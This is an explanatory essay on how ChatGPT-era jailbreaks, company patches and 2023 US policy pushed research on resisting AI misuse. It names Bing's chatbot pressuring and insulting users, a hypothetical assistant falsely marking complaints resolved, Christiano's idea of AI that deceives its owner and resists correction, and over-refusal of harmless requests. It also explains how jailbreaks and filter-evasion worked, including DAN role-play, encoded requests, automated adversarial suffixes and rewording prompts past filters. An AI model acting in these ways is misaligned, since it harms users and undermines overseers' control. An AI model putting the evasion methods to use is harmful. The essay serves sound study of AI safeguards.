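# How commercial deployment and policy pressure drove research on resisting AI misuse

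## What were robustness researchers working on before ChatGPT?

Robustness research studies how to keep an AI model working when its inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. The modern field was about nine years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then, most of the work concerned image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. A much smaller group, worried about what future AI systems might do of their own accord, was trying to build models that never fail badly on any input. Neither group spent much effort on members of the public who might talk a chatbot into giving harmful help, though by 2022 Anthropic and DeepMind had begun to study how people could provoke a chatbot into behaving badly.

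### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A language model first learns from a vast amount of text to continue any text it is given. At that stage it will continue a request for burglary tips much as it would a request for a recipe, so developers train it further. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the idea behind the usual method, which has two steps: use feedback from users to learn what they want, then train the system to do it.

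*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of how Anthropic used one common form of refusal training, which means training a model to decline harmful requests. Paid workers chatted with a model that offered two possible replies at each turn, and they chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness. They then trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, until its replies scored well. Since a model can be harmless by never helping anyone, they had the second model score helpfulness too. The chatbot learns to refuse from thousands of comparisons rather than from written rules, so it may not refuse a harmful request phrased in a way that none of the workers thought of.

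A jailbreak is a prompting technique that exploits such gaps to get a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests, so an attacker does not need a new one for each.

Jailbreaks matter mainly for misuse, which is harm done by a person who uses an AI model as a tool. For example, a swindler might get a chatbot to write emails in the voice of a bank. Misalignment is harm that arises because the model itself pursues aims its developers did not intend. A customer-service assistant rewarded for closing complaints could learn to mark them "resolved" without resolving anything, even though no user has attacked it. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an extreme form, calling an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its owner and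 resists correction.

Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse of a deployed model. Besides refusal training, they include safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check inputs or outputs and block any they classify as harmful. Companies also monitor how people use their models and limit who may use them. Under tiered access, vetted users get a less restricted model than the general public. Any of these measures can block a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. The risk is greatest with dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question. Whether an answer is dangerous depends on its uplift, which is how much more harm the model enables a person to do than they could with the tools they already have. AI companies later wrote such judgements into safety frameworks,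 which are published policies stating which capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

The older of the two research traditions began with image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. The exact smallest change is hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every network and every sample they studied, they found an altered image that a person could hardly tell from the original. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every image an ostrich. The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

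The result depended on altering the images deliberately. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still classified about half correctly. It got none right when they made much smaller changes designed to fool it. Images that cause these errors are rare enough that random testing seldom finds them, but a deliberate search finds them quickly. Many of the altered digits also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so an attacker could develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

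The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer finds inputs that the model gets wrong, adds them to the training data with the right answers, and repeats the process. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version. In the later standard form, the developer looks for the model settings that give the smallest error after an attacker has made the worst change allowed to each image. Researchers proposed dozens of other defences, but most did not last. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine from a single leading conference and found that seven hid the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change an image, but left the model's underlying errors in place. The three researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other in part by reconstructing or approximating the gradient.

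The sample included every defence from the conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, except two that came with mathematical proofs. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen newer defences, even though the inventors had tried to test them against attacks tailored to their weaknesses. The total number of circumvented defences later passed 50, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). The basic reason, according to Athalye and colleagues, is that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. This applies equally to chatbots.

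Adversarial training did survive, but with much lower accuracy. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, the best-known version kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs, where an ordinary network scores 95% without an attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one type of attack to another, and finds no defence satisfactory even now. So when chatbots arrived, the experts on attacking neural networks had excellent attacks but few defences they trusted. *Position* (2025) argues that the field had made slow progress even on a "toy" form of the problem, and that language models pose harder versions of it.

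### Models that never fail badly

The second tradition came out of alignment research, and its adversary was mostly hypothetical. In February 2018 Christiano argued that a powerful AI system could do irreversible damage quickly if it failed, so good average behaviour would not be enough. He wanted worst-case reliability, meaning that a model never fails badly on any input. He thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI with ordinary machine learning might prove impossible. An updated version of the argument appeared in January 2019.

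Christiano narrowed the goal to make it more achievable. A model may make innocent mistakes, but it must never use its intelligence to do something actively bad. He saw some promise in adversarial training, in mathematical proofs that no input leads to disaster, and in looking inside a model to see what it is computing. He also gave the main objection to adversarial training. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, testers will find the early failures and run out of time, and the rest will turn up in the world, which is far larger than any training process. Proofs are difficult for a different reason, which is that nobody can write down a precise specification of "catastrophe". One commenter thought all three approaches would be very hard to scale and saw no reason for optimism about guarantees. Christiano largely agreed about the difficulty but had found no obstacle that he considered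 fatal.

Redwood Research, a small alignment organisation, tested the idea in an experiment that Christiano proposed and Redwood funded. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce a physical injury to any character. A separate classifier read each proposed sentence and rejected any that seemed to do so. Injury stood in for catastrophe because people without special training can recognise it. The filter had the same form as what companies would later call a safety classifier.

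The team first trained the classifier on some 166,000 labelled story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the classifier would wrongly accept.
- GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the versions that still got through.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested substitutes that would lower its score.

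They also set the classifier to reject anything it judged more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. This threw out over half of the proposed sentences, yet human raters liked the surviving text almost exactly as much as unfiltered text.

The final classifier missed only two of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in a fresh sample of 100,033 from ordinary stories. The version without adversarial training also missed two, so the low miss rate came from the cautious threshold. Adversarial training did help under attack, where it raised the time a contractor needed to find a failure from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. Doubling the time is a respectable result if the filter only has to make failures harder to find, but a poor one if it must never fail.

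The team later conceded that it had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. One member took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies on the spot; the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10% and let it through. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks, in which case the measured gain would overstate the real one. It moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check.

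### Red-teaming in 2022

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. The practice goes back to American military simulations of the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). By 2022 AI companies were applying it to chatbots they expected people to use, which brought the work closer to research on misuse than anything Redwood had done.

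Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, automated attacks on a chatbot in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote half a million questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out 18,444 offensive answers, a rate of 3.7%. When the researchers rewarded the questioning model for eliciting offensive answers, the rate rose above 40%, but the questions became much less varied. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, for example in questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The method also misses offensive answers that its classifier fails to recognise, and Perez and colleagues recommended using it alongside human testers.

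At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues had 324 American crowdworkers attack language models and collected 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from some 50 workers. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to an automatic harmlessness score, but size made no clear difference to the attackers' own ratings of their success. The model that was hardest to attack drafted sixteen replies and offered only the two least harmful, and the researchers thought it was safer partly because it was evasive. Even the best models produced harmful replies.

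The crowdworkers mostly tried to get the model to say something nasty. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, the most common themes were discrimination, hate speech, violence, dishonest behaviour and bullying. The researchers found no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. When workers asked about bombs or drugs, the team could not judge how dangerous the answers were because it lacked expertise in weapons and chemistry. People reviewing the same conversation often disagreed about whether the attack had worked. In informal tests, the researchers found that the model would turn offensive if they asked it to play a malevolent character, a weakness that ChatGPT's users soon made famous. Ganguli and colleagues said they had done this work "in isolation". The field had no shared norms for red-teaming, and companies had strong reasons to keep embarrassing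 results to themselves.

### How to tell whether pressure caused research

Research on jailbreaks grew after ChatGPT. That it grew *because* of commercial and political pressure is a separate claim, and it needs separate evidence.

Researchers' stated reasons for their work are the easiest evidence to find and to fake, since any introduction can cite a current worry. Perez and colleagues opened their paper with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company took down in 2016 after users goaded it into posting racist tweets. Fear of public embarrassment was already a motive for this research nine months before ChatGPT, so a later paper that cites the same fear is, by itself, weak evidence of what prompted the work. A company's statement that it changed a plan in response to a particular event is stronger evidence, especially if the change cost it money or delayed a product.

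Redwood already had an adversarial training team in August 2022, when Daniel Ziegler was interviewed as its leader on the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The team existed before ChatGPT was released, so jailbreaks of ChatGPT can't explain why it was formed. For work that began later, a short gap after a specific demand only suggests that the demand prompted it, though the evidence is stronger if the work matches what was demanded.

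Staff numbers and budgets are harder to exaggerate, though companies rarely publish them. Robustness research started with little of either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a lay account of the injury experiment, the work needed a dozen researchers and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, the whole set of attacks would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages, excluding the researchers' salaries. Growth from so small a base can look dramatic in percentage terms, so absolute numbers matter, as does whether robustness took a larger share of staff and spending at companies that were themselves growing fast.

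The most convincing evidence that outside pressure drove this research would be work that stopped when the pressure did. For example, a company might disband a team after a government withdrew its demand, even as the company's models kept improving. Even then, the team might have been disbanded for another reason. Redwood changed course when its results were disappointing, with no apparent outside demand. The example requires models to keep improving because their improvement is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. A more capable model is more useful to criminals, more alarming to governments and more interesting to researchers, so pressure and research could increase together without either causing the other.

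## What did the first public jailbreaks change at the companies?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days people were sharing ways around its refusals. On 4 December, Willison (2022) invited readers of his programming blog to ask the chatbot for ideas for crimes and persuade it to answer when it refused. His post, *A new AI game*, suggested asking on behalf of the villains in a novel, for example. He noted that people were already calling this "jailbreaking", and he doubted that OpenAI could fix it.

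Over the next year the companies patched, filtered and restricted their chatbots, often soon after a public embarrassment. But some of their more serious safety work had begun before ChatGPT was released.

### DAN and Jailbreak Chat

The best-known jailbreak appeared on Reddit in December 2022. A 22-year-old student, who gave his name only as Walker, told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who did not have to obey the rules. In character, the chatbot gave opinions on Hitler and named the CIA as President Kennedy's killer. Walker wanted to show that the restrictions "aren't necessarily that strict", according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023).

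Within days, some users found that the DAN prompt no longer worked. Suspecting that OpenAI had intervened, they reworded it until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. The version that went viral in February 2023 threatened the character with extinction if it kept refusing. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told The Washington Post in December 2022 that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Quick patches were therefore possible, but users could only infer them from the chatbot's behaviour.

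In early 2023, Alex Albert, a computer science student, opened Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. He compared getting past a refusal to unlocking the next level of a video game, as Metz reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (2023).

Role-play worked because chatbots are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called this conflict "competing objectives". The DAN prompt gave the model long, detailed instructions to play someone who never refuses. A refusal would have broken those instructions and been an unlikely continuation of the scene, so the model often answered.

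Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by altering other attacks that relied on the same conflict. When they replaced the part meant to create the conflict with something neutral or opposite, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% in one case and from 25% to zero in another. This confirmation was indirect because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the details of how they trained their models.

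The researchers identified a second weakness, "mismatched generalization". When developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, they use a much narrower range of text than it originally learned from. For example, GPT-4 could read requests written in a common computer encoding, but it refused them less reliably than the same requests in plain English.

### Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Two kinds of failure followed, and press coverage tended to treat them as one.

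Kevin Liu, a 21-year-old start-up founder, got Microsoft's chatbot to disclose its code name, Sydney, and its hidden instructions, including one to keep them confidential. The Washington Post called this prompt injection. Willison had distinguished that from jailbreaking, because prompt injection exploits products that combine a company's trusted instructions with someone else's text in a single prompt. Under either label, Liu deliberately extracted information that the developer meant to withhold.

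The other was a chatbot behaving badly towards people who had not attacked it. It accused testers of lying when they corrected it about the date, according to Fortune (2023). A later Fortune story (2023) reported that, months earlier, a previous version had told a user in India named Gupta that he was "irrelevant and doomed". Stronger refusals would not have helped these people, because they had not asked for anything the chatbot should have refused.

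In the most famous conversation, the user invited some of the chatbot's disturbing answers but not others. Roose (2023) described the two-hour exchange in the New York Times on 16 February, in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. He had invited dark answers by asking about the chatbot's "shadow self", a term from Jungian psychology for the hidden part of a personality, and it wrote about hacking computers and spreading misinformation. But it also declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife, neither of which he had asked for. The declaration came "out of nowhere" in his account, which The Irish Times reprinted as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it* (2023).

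The next day Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 exchanges a day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long chats could "confuse" the model, and that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. In a later post, quoted by the investment site TipRanks, the company said it had set the limits in response to "a handful of cases" of such confusion. This is good evidence that the incidents caused the change, because Microsoft itself linked the limits to particular incidents and imposed them a day after the most embarrassing one appeared in print.

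Users complained, and four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges per conversation and 60 a day. By 24 February the daily limit was 100, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). The limits were also a poor defence against jailbreaks, because many of them, like DAN, needed only one message.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Gupta had already seen an earlier version behave this way outside the lab, which weakens that defence.

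DAN and Roose's conversation with Bing can't explain all of Microsoft's safety work, because some of it began before either. Microsoft's *The new Bing*, published in April 2023, dates the company's first red-teaming of GPT-4 with OpenAI to late summer 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft staff also red-teamed the Bing chatbot in several rounds before its launch. To measure harmful replies at scale, they had one AI system play a user, following scripts written by specialists, and had GPT-4 label the resulting conversations. Microsoft also developed a metric for jailbreaks and put safety classifiers on both prompts and replies.

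Companies had responded to earlier embarrassments by withdrawing the product. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, in November 2022, each after its bad output made headlines. Bing Chat made headlines too, in February 2023, but Microsoft kept it running, probably because it was central to the company's attempt to take business from Google. Google also had a lot to lose, and its share price fell that same month after its own chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in its launch announcement. Because withdrawing a chatbot had become so expensive, companies had more reason to pay for safeguards.

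### GPT-4 and OpenAI's patches

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security attacked the model before release. An early version gave one of them steps for making a dangerous chemical, and OpenAI collected extra training data to make the model refuse such requests. Microsoft and OpenAI were red-teaming GPT-4 by late summer 2022, so at least some of this work predates the first public jailbreaks of ChatGPT.

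OpenAI also changed its refusal training. It used GPT-4 itself to grade replies against a written rubric, which distinguished proper refusals from evasive ones and harmful answers from harmless ones. These grades became part of the training reward, so the model was rewarded for refusing dangerous requests and, to discourage over-refusal, for answering harmless ones.

By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to respond to requests for forbidden content. It followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out offensive language, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

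These are large improvements, but they did not stop determined attackers, and OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests, half taken from OpenAI's report. It answered 3% of the requests when asked directly and 75% when asked with a popular role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat.

OpenAI was fairly relaxed about jailbreakers in public. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them, though it would warn, suspend or ban people who kept breaking its rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was "considering" a bounty programme or a network of red-teamers.

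### The academic response

Three studies from the summer of 2023 shaped much of the later research. They tested models that companies have since replaced many times, so the success rates they reported don't show how current systems perform.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a few controls, with 32 requests on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and labelled the replies by hand. For each request, at least one attack worked on every model. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 new requests that both GPT-4 and Claude had refused when asked directly. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The researchers counted any reply that addressed the request as a success and did not grade its accuracy, so these figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much the replies would help someone cause harm.

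Claude refused every role-play attack, including the ones that worked on GPT-4. It even refused a harmless question placed inside one of those prompts. Anthropic had apparently trained it to reject harmful role-play, but other kinds of attack still worked. This is some evidence that Anthropic had fixed a known weakness. DAN was not necessarily the reason, since Anthropic's own red-teamers had noticed the role-play problem before ChatGPT came out.

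Wei and colleagues argued that bigger models would not solve the problem. GPT-3.5 resisted encoded requests only because it could not read them, whereas GPT-4 could and sometimes complied. A safety classifier much less capable than the model it guards would miss such requests because it could not understand them. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model.

The second study, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), applied the older research on adversarial examples to chatbots. One of its researchers, Nicholas Carlini, had helped break many defences of image classifiers. The team had a computer search for strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, made a model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search needed access to a model's inner workings, so they ran it on freely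 available models, looking for strings that worked on 25 requests at once. They then tried the strings on commercial models whose workings they could not see, using 388 further requests.

| Model | Answered when asked directly | Answered with at least one of the strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
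| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because Zou and colleagues checked eight replies per attempt from PaLM-2 and counted the attempt as a success if any reply was harmful. They suspected that the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models because one of the free models had been trained on ChatGPT's output. Still, the result changed the problem for defenders, because a company could patch the prompts it found on Reddit, but a program could keep producing new ones. The researchers also warned that developers of image classifiers almost never used even the best defences.

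In the third study, *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared a jailbreak only once, although 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Jailbreak Chat contributed 79 prompts and stopped updating after May 2023. From September most new jailbreaks appeared on websites that collected prompts of every kind.

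The team tested 55 of the prompts on 390 questions that OpenAI's policies ruled out. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time with these prompts and 41% without them. The questions ranged from malware to political lobbying, and GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the lobbying questions without any jailbreak. The effect of the jailbreaks is clearer on questions about illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5% to 52%.

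Shen and colleagues repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The jailbreaks succeeded almost as often on the June 2023 version, at 67.1%, but only 10.3% of the time on the version from 6 November. That model refused even to add one and one when the question was placed inside a jailbreak prompt that no longer worked. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. Small changes to the wording got around it, raising the most effective prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

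### Embarrassment and harm

Much of what people got from jailbreaks in these months was harmless or silly. Albert used them to get better imitations of Hemingway, but also directions for building weapons. One jailbreak could get GPT-4 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Jenna Burrell, research director at the technology research group Data & Society, told Metz that she mostly saw "playful hacker behavior" that could become less playful. Neither Microsoft, in its notice about the Bing limits, nor OpenAI, in its statement to Metz, mentioned anyone harmed by a jailbreak.

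The companies may have been acting on harm they expected as well as on embarrassment. Brockman wrote that the stakes would go up "a *lot*" over time, and OpenAI had already recruited experts on biological risk when the public jailbreaks were mostly about offensive opinions.

The companies' choice of fixes offers clues to their motives. The November 2023 safeguard blocked famous prompts regardless of the question inside them, but often failed once somebody reworded them. It offered little protection against a skilled criminal, who could reword a prompt in a few tries. It was much more useful against people who copied prompts from a website, whether they wanted a funny screenshot or intended harm. Fear of serious misuse explains training GPT-4 to refuse recipes for dangerous chemicals better than embarrassment does, because that training would have done little to prevent a repeat of DAN's remarks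 on Hitler.

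## Why did Washington press companies on biological and cyber misuse in 2023, and what did they promise?

Jailbreaks became a national security topic in Washington within months of ChatGPT's release. Biologists and AI executives told officials that chatbots might soon help an amateur make a biological weapon. By the end of October 2023, fifteen companies had promised the White House that they would test their new models for biological and cyber misuse, and President Joe Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their results to the government. The promises were voluntary, and Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Later experiments supported the fear about biological weapons much less than the early demonstrations had, although they do not measure what the newest models can do.

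### How biological misuse reached policymakers

One of those demonstrations used DAN, the role-play prompt with which people had made fun of OpenAI's restrictions the previous winter. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described it in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* In a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4, Bing, Google's Bard and other chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, outlined how laboratories make viruses from synthetic DNA, pointed to published protocols and suggested ways to compensate for a lack of laboratory skill.

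Refusals were rare, and two groups got past them with jailbreaks they found by searching the web. The third group said it was worried about laboratory accidents and met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that refusal training had failed. They wanted outside experts to test large models before release, developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data (under 1% of the biomedical literature, by their estimate), and suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen every order.

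The exercise was good evidence that refusals were easy to avoid, but weak evidence that the chatbots were dangerous. Every group used a chatbot, so nobody could tell what the students would have found with a search engine alone, and nobody tried to make anything. Soice and colleagues called it "a qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that the chatbots had missed a serious obstacle to making one of the four viruses. They worried about the next virus that scientists identified as dangerous, and did not think any of these four was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic.

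The wider argument was that people who wanted to kill on a large scale have sometimes failed because they lacked knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed. This may have been because its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot might have corrected this misunderstanding. Sandbrink left open whether the chatbots of 2023 were any more useful than a search engine for learning such things.

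Anthropic had been looking into the same question since the start of the year. It hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, which spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of Claude, according to Semafor. Casagrande (2023) described the method to senators that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. His team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of an attack and asked each at least ten times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost every question correctly at least once. Versions that imitated models from several months or a year earlier did much worse. Casagrande thought the same study a year before would have found little to worry about, which suggests the concern arose in 2023 partly because the models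 had improved.

Anthropic's chief executive presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that AI could already fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years, unless developers took precautions. He only suspected that something similar might be possible for cyberattacks. He said Anthropic had since trained its models to be less likely to answer dangerous biological questions and had built systems to catch users who asked them. He wanted Congress to require safety tests before any new model was released, and accepted that this might slow the whole industry. Senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express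 bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

Casagrande also took a small black box containing a dozen test tubes to brief officials at the White House, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The tubes held the ingredients for a potential pandemic agent, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes what appears to be the same box and credits the idea partly to Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who had conceived the classroom exercise. The demonstration was dramatic and effective, but an expert had chosen the questions and recognised the right answers, and the ingredients were still unassembled. An amateur would have had to handle both the questioning and the assembly.

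Washington's alarm over biology came largely from the companies and their consultants. Anthropic had already changed its models before Amodei asked for a law, so government pressure was not what first made it take biological misuse seriously. The people giving the warnings were also a small, connected group. Gryphon tested models for Anthropic, worked with the RAND Corporation (a policy research organisation) on an experiment, and wrote the tasks for another at OpenAI. Esvelt has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some overlap was hard to avoid because the field has few experts, but it meant that officials who heard the same warning from several sources were not getting independent findings. Gryphon also stood to gain if companies bought more testing.

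### The voluntary commitments

Four days before Amodei testified, seven companies accepted eight commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In September, eight more companies accepted a slightly softer version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*.

| | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
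| Models covered | Those more powerful overall than any model yet released | Those more powerful overall than the company's own best model |
| Biological and cyber testing | For all major public releases of covered models | The same, but only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" |

Under the first commitment, both company staff and outsiders would red-team models for misuse, harm to society and "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". Companies would give significant attention to whether a model could "lower barriers to entry" for someone developing a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, and whether it could help people find and exploit software flaws. The cyber clause allowed for dual use, since defenders can use the same ability to find flaws before attackers do, and a company might reasonably decide to keep that ability in its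 model.

Other commitments related more closely to jailbreak research. The companies pledged to advance research on making AI systems more robust against misuse, share information about attempts to get around safeguards, and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses.

The July commitments covered none of the products people were using at the time, because the testing promise applied only to new models that surpassed a named group including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The commitments also contained no pass mark, inspector or penalty. A company could test a new model, find that it gave dangerous help, publish what it responsibly could and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to red-team. In his testimony, Amodei urged Congress to make the tests compulsory and require models to pass them.

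For several signatories, the red-teaming promise described work they already did. Anthropic had hired Gryphon months earlier, and OpenAI and Microsoft had been testing GPT-4 since 2022. The clause most likely to have led to something new was the one about sharing information, in which companies agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for that purpose. The close match in content and timing does not prove that the White House had the idea first, since the companies negotiated the commitments and may have suggested the clause themselves.

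### Hackers at DEF CON

The White House had also asked for a public test. In May 2023 it announced that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI would let visitors to DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, attack their models that August. AI Village, which hosts AI events at the conference, organised the contest with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, and Scale AI built the platform. Sven Cattell, AI Village's founder, complained that companies' red teams worked mostly in private. He argued in CyberScoop's *Coming to DEF CON 31* that the models' problems would persist "until more people know how to red team and assess them".

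Thousands of people took part, including visitors from 16 community colleges. Later that month Alan Mislove, an official in the White House science office, which had helped design the challenges, wrote that the organisers were still analysing the results and would pass the data to the companies. He concluded that outside red-teaming could reveal bias, discrimination and invasions of privacy as well as threats to safety and security, but he did not mention biological weapons. CyberScoop's preview listed instructions for making toxins among many other risks, including disinformation, malware, phishing emails, and biased or false answers.

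A public contest works well for finding slurs and invented facts, which anyone can recognise, because a large and varied crowd will think of prompts that a company's staff would not. It is much less suited to biological risks, because few people can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work. Even Anthropic's own researchers could not tell in 2022 how dangerous their model's answers about weapons were. A correct answer would also be dangerous in itself, so a public event is a bad place to produce one. Companies therefore kept biological testing private and gave it to specialists such as Gryphon, but this meant outsiders could not check the results.

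The benefit to safeguards is also uncertain, because a record of successful attacks helps only if a company uses it to change its models, and nothing obliged the companies to do so. DEF CON mostly tested for the kind of failure that had embarrassed companies the previous winter, while the commitments focused much more on national security.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, Biden added legal requirements to the companies' promises. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence.

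Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the companies had done to improve those results. The government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was to write guidance on testing. Until it did, companies also had to report the results of tests, if they had run any, on whether their models made it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, or helped people find and exploit software flaws.

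The order applied to large general-purpose models that posed a serious security risk or that someone could easily modify to pose one. It covered these models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to block the dangerous uses, so a company could not avoid reporting, the order's main requirement, by training its model to refuse. This was a sensible precaution, given how easily the MIT students had got round refusals. But it also meant that the order gave companies little reason to prevent jailbreaks, though it did give them a reason to test for them.

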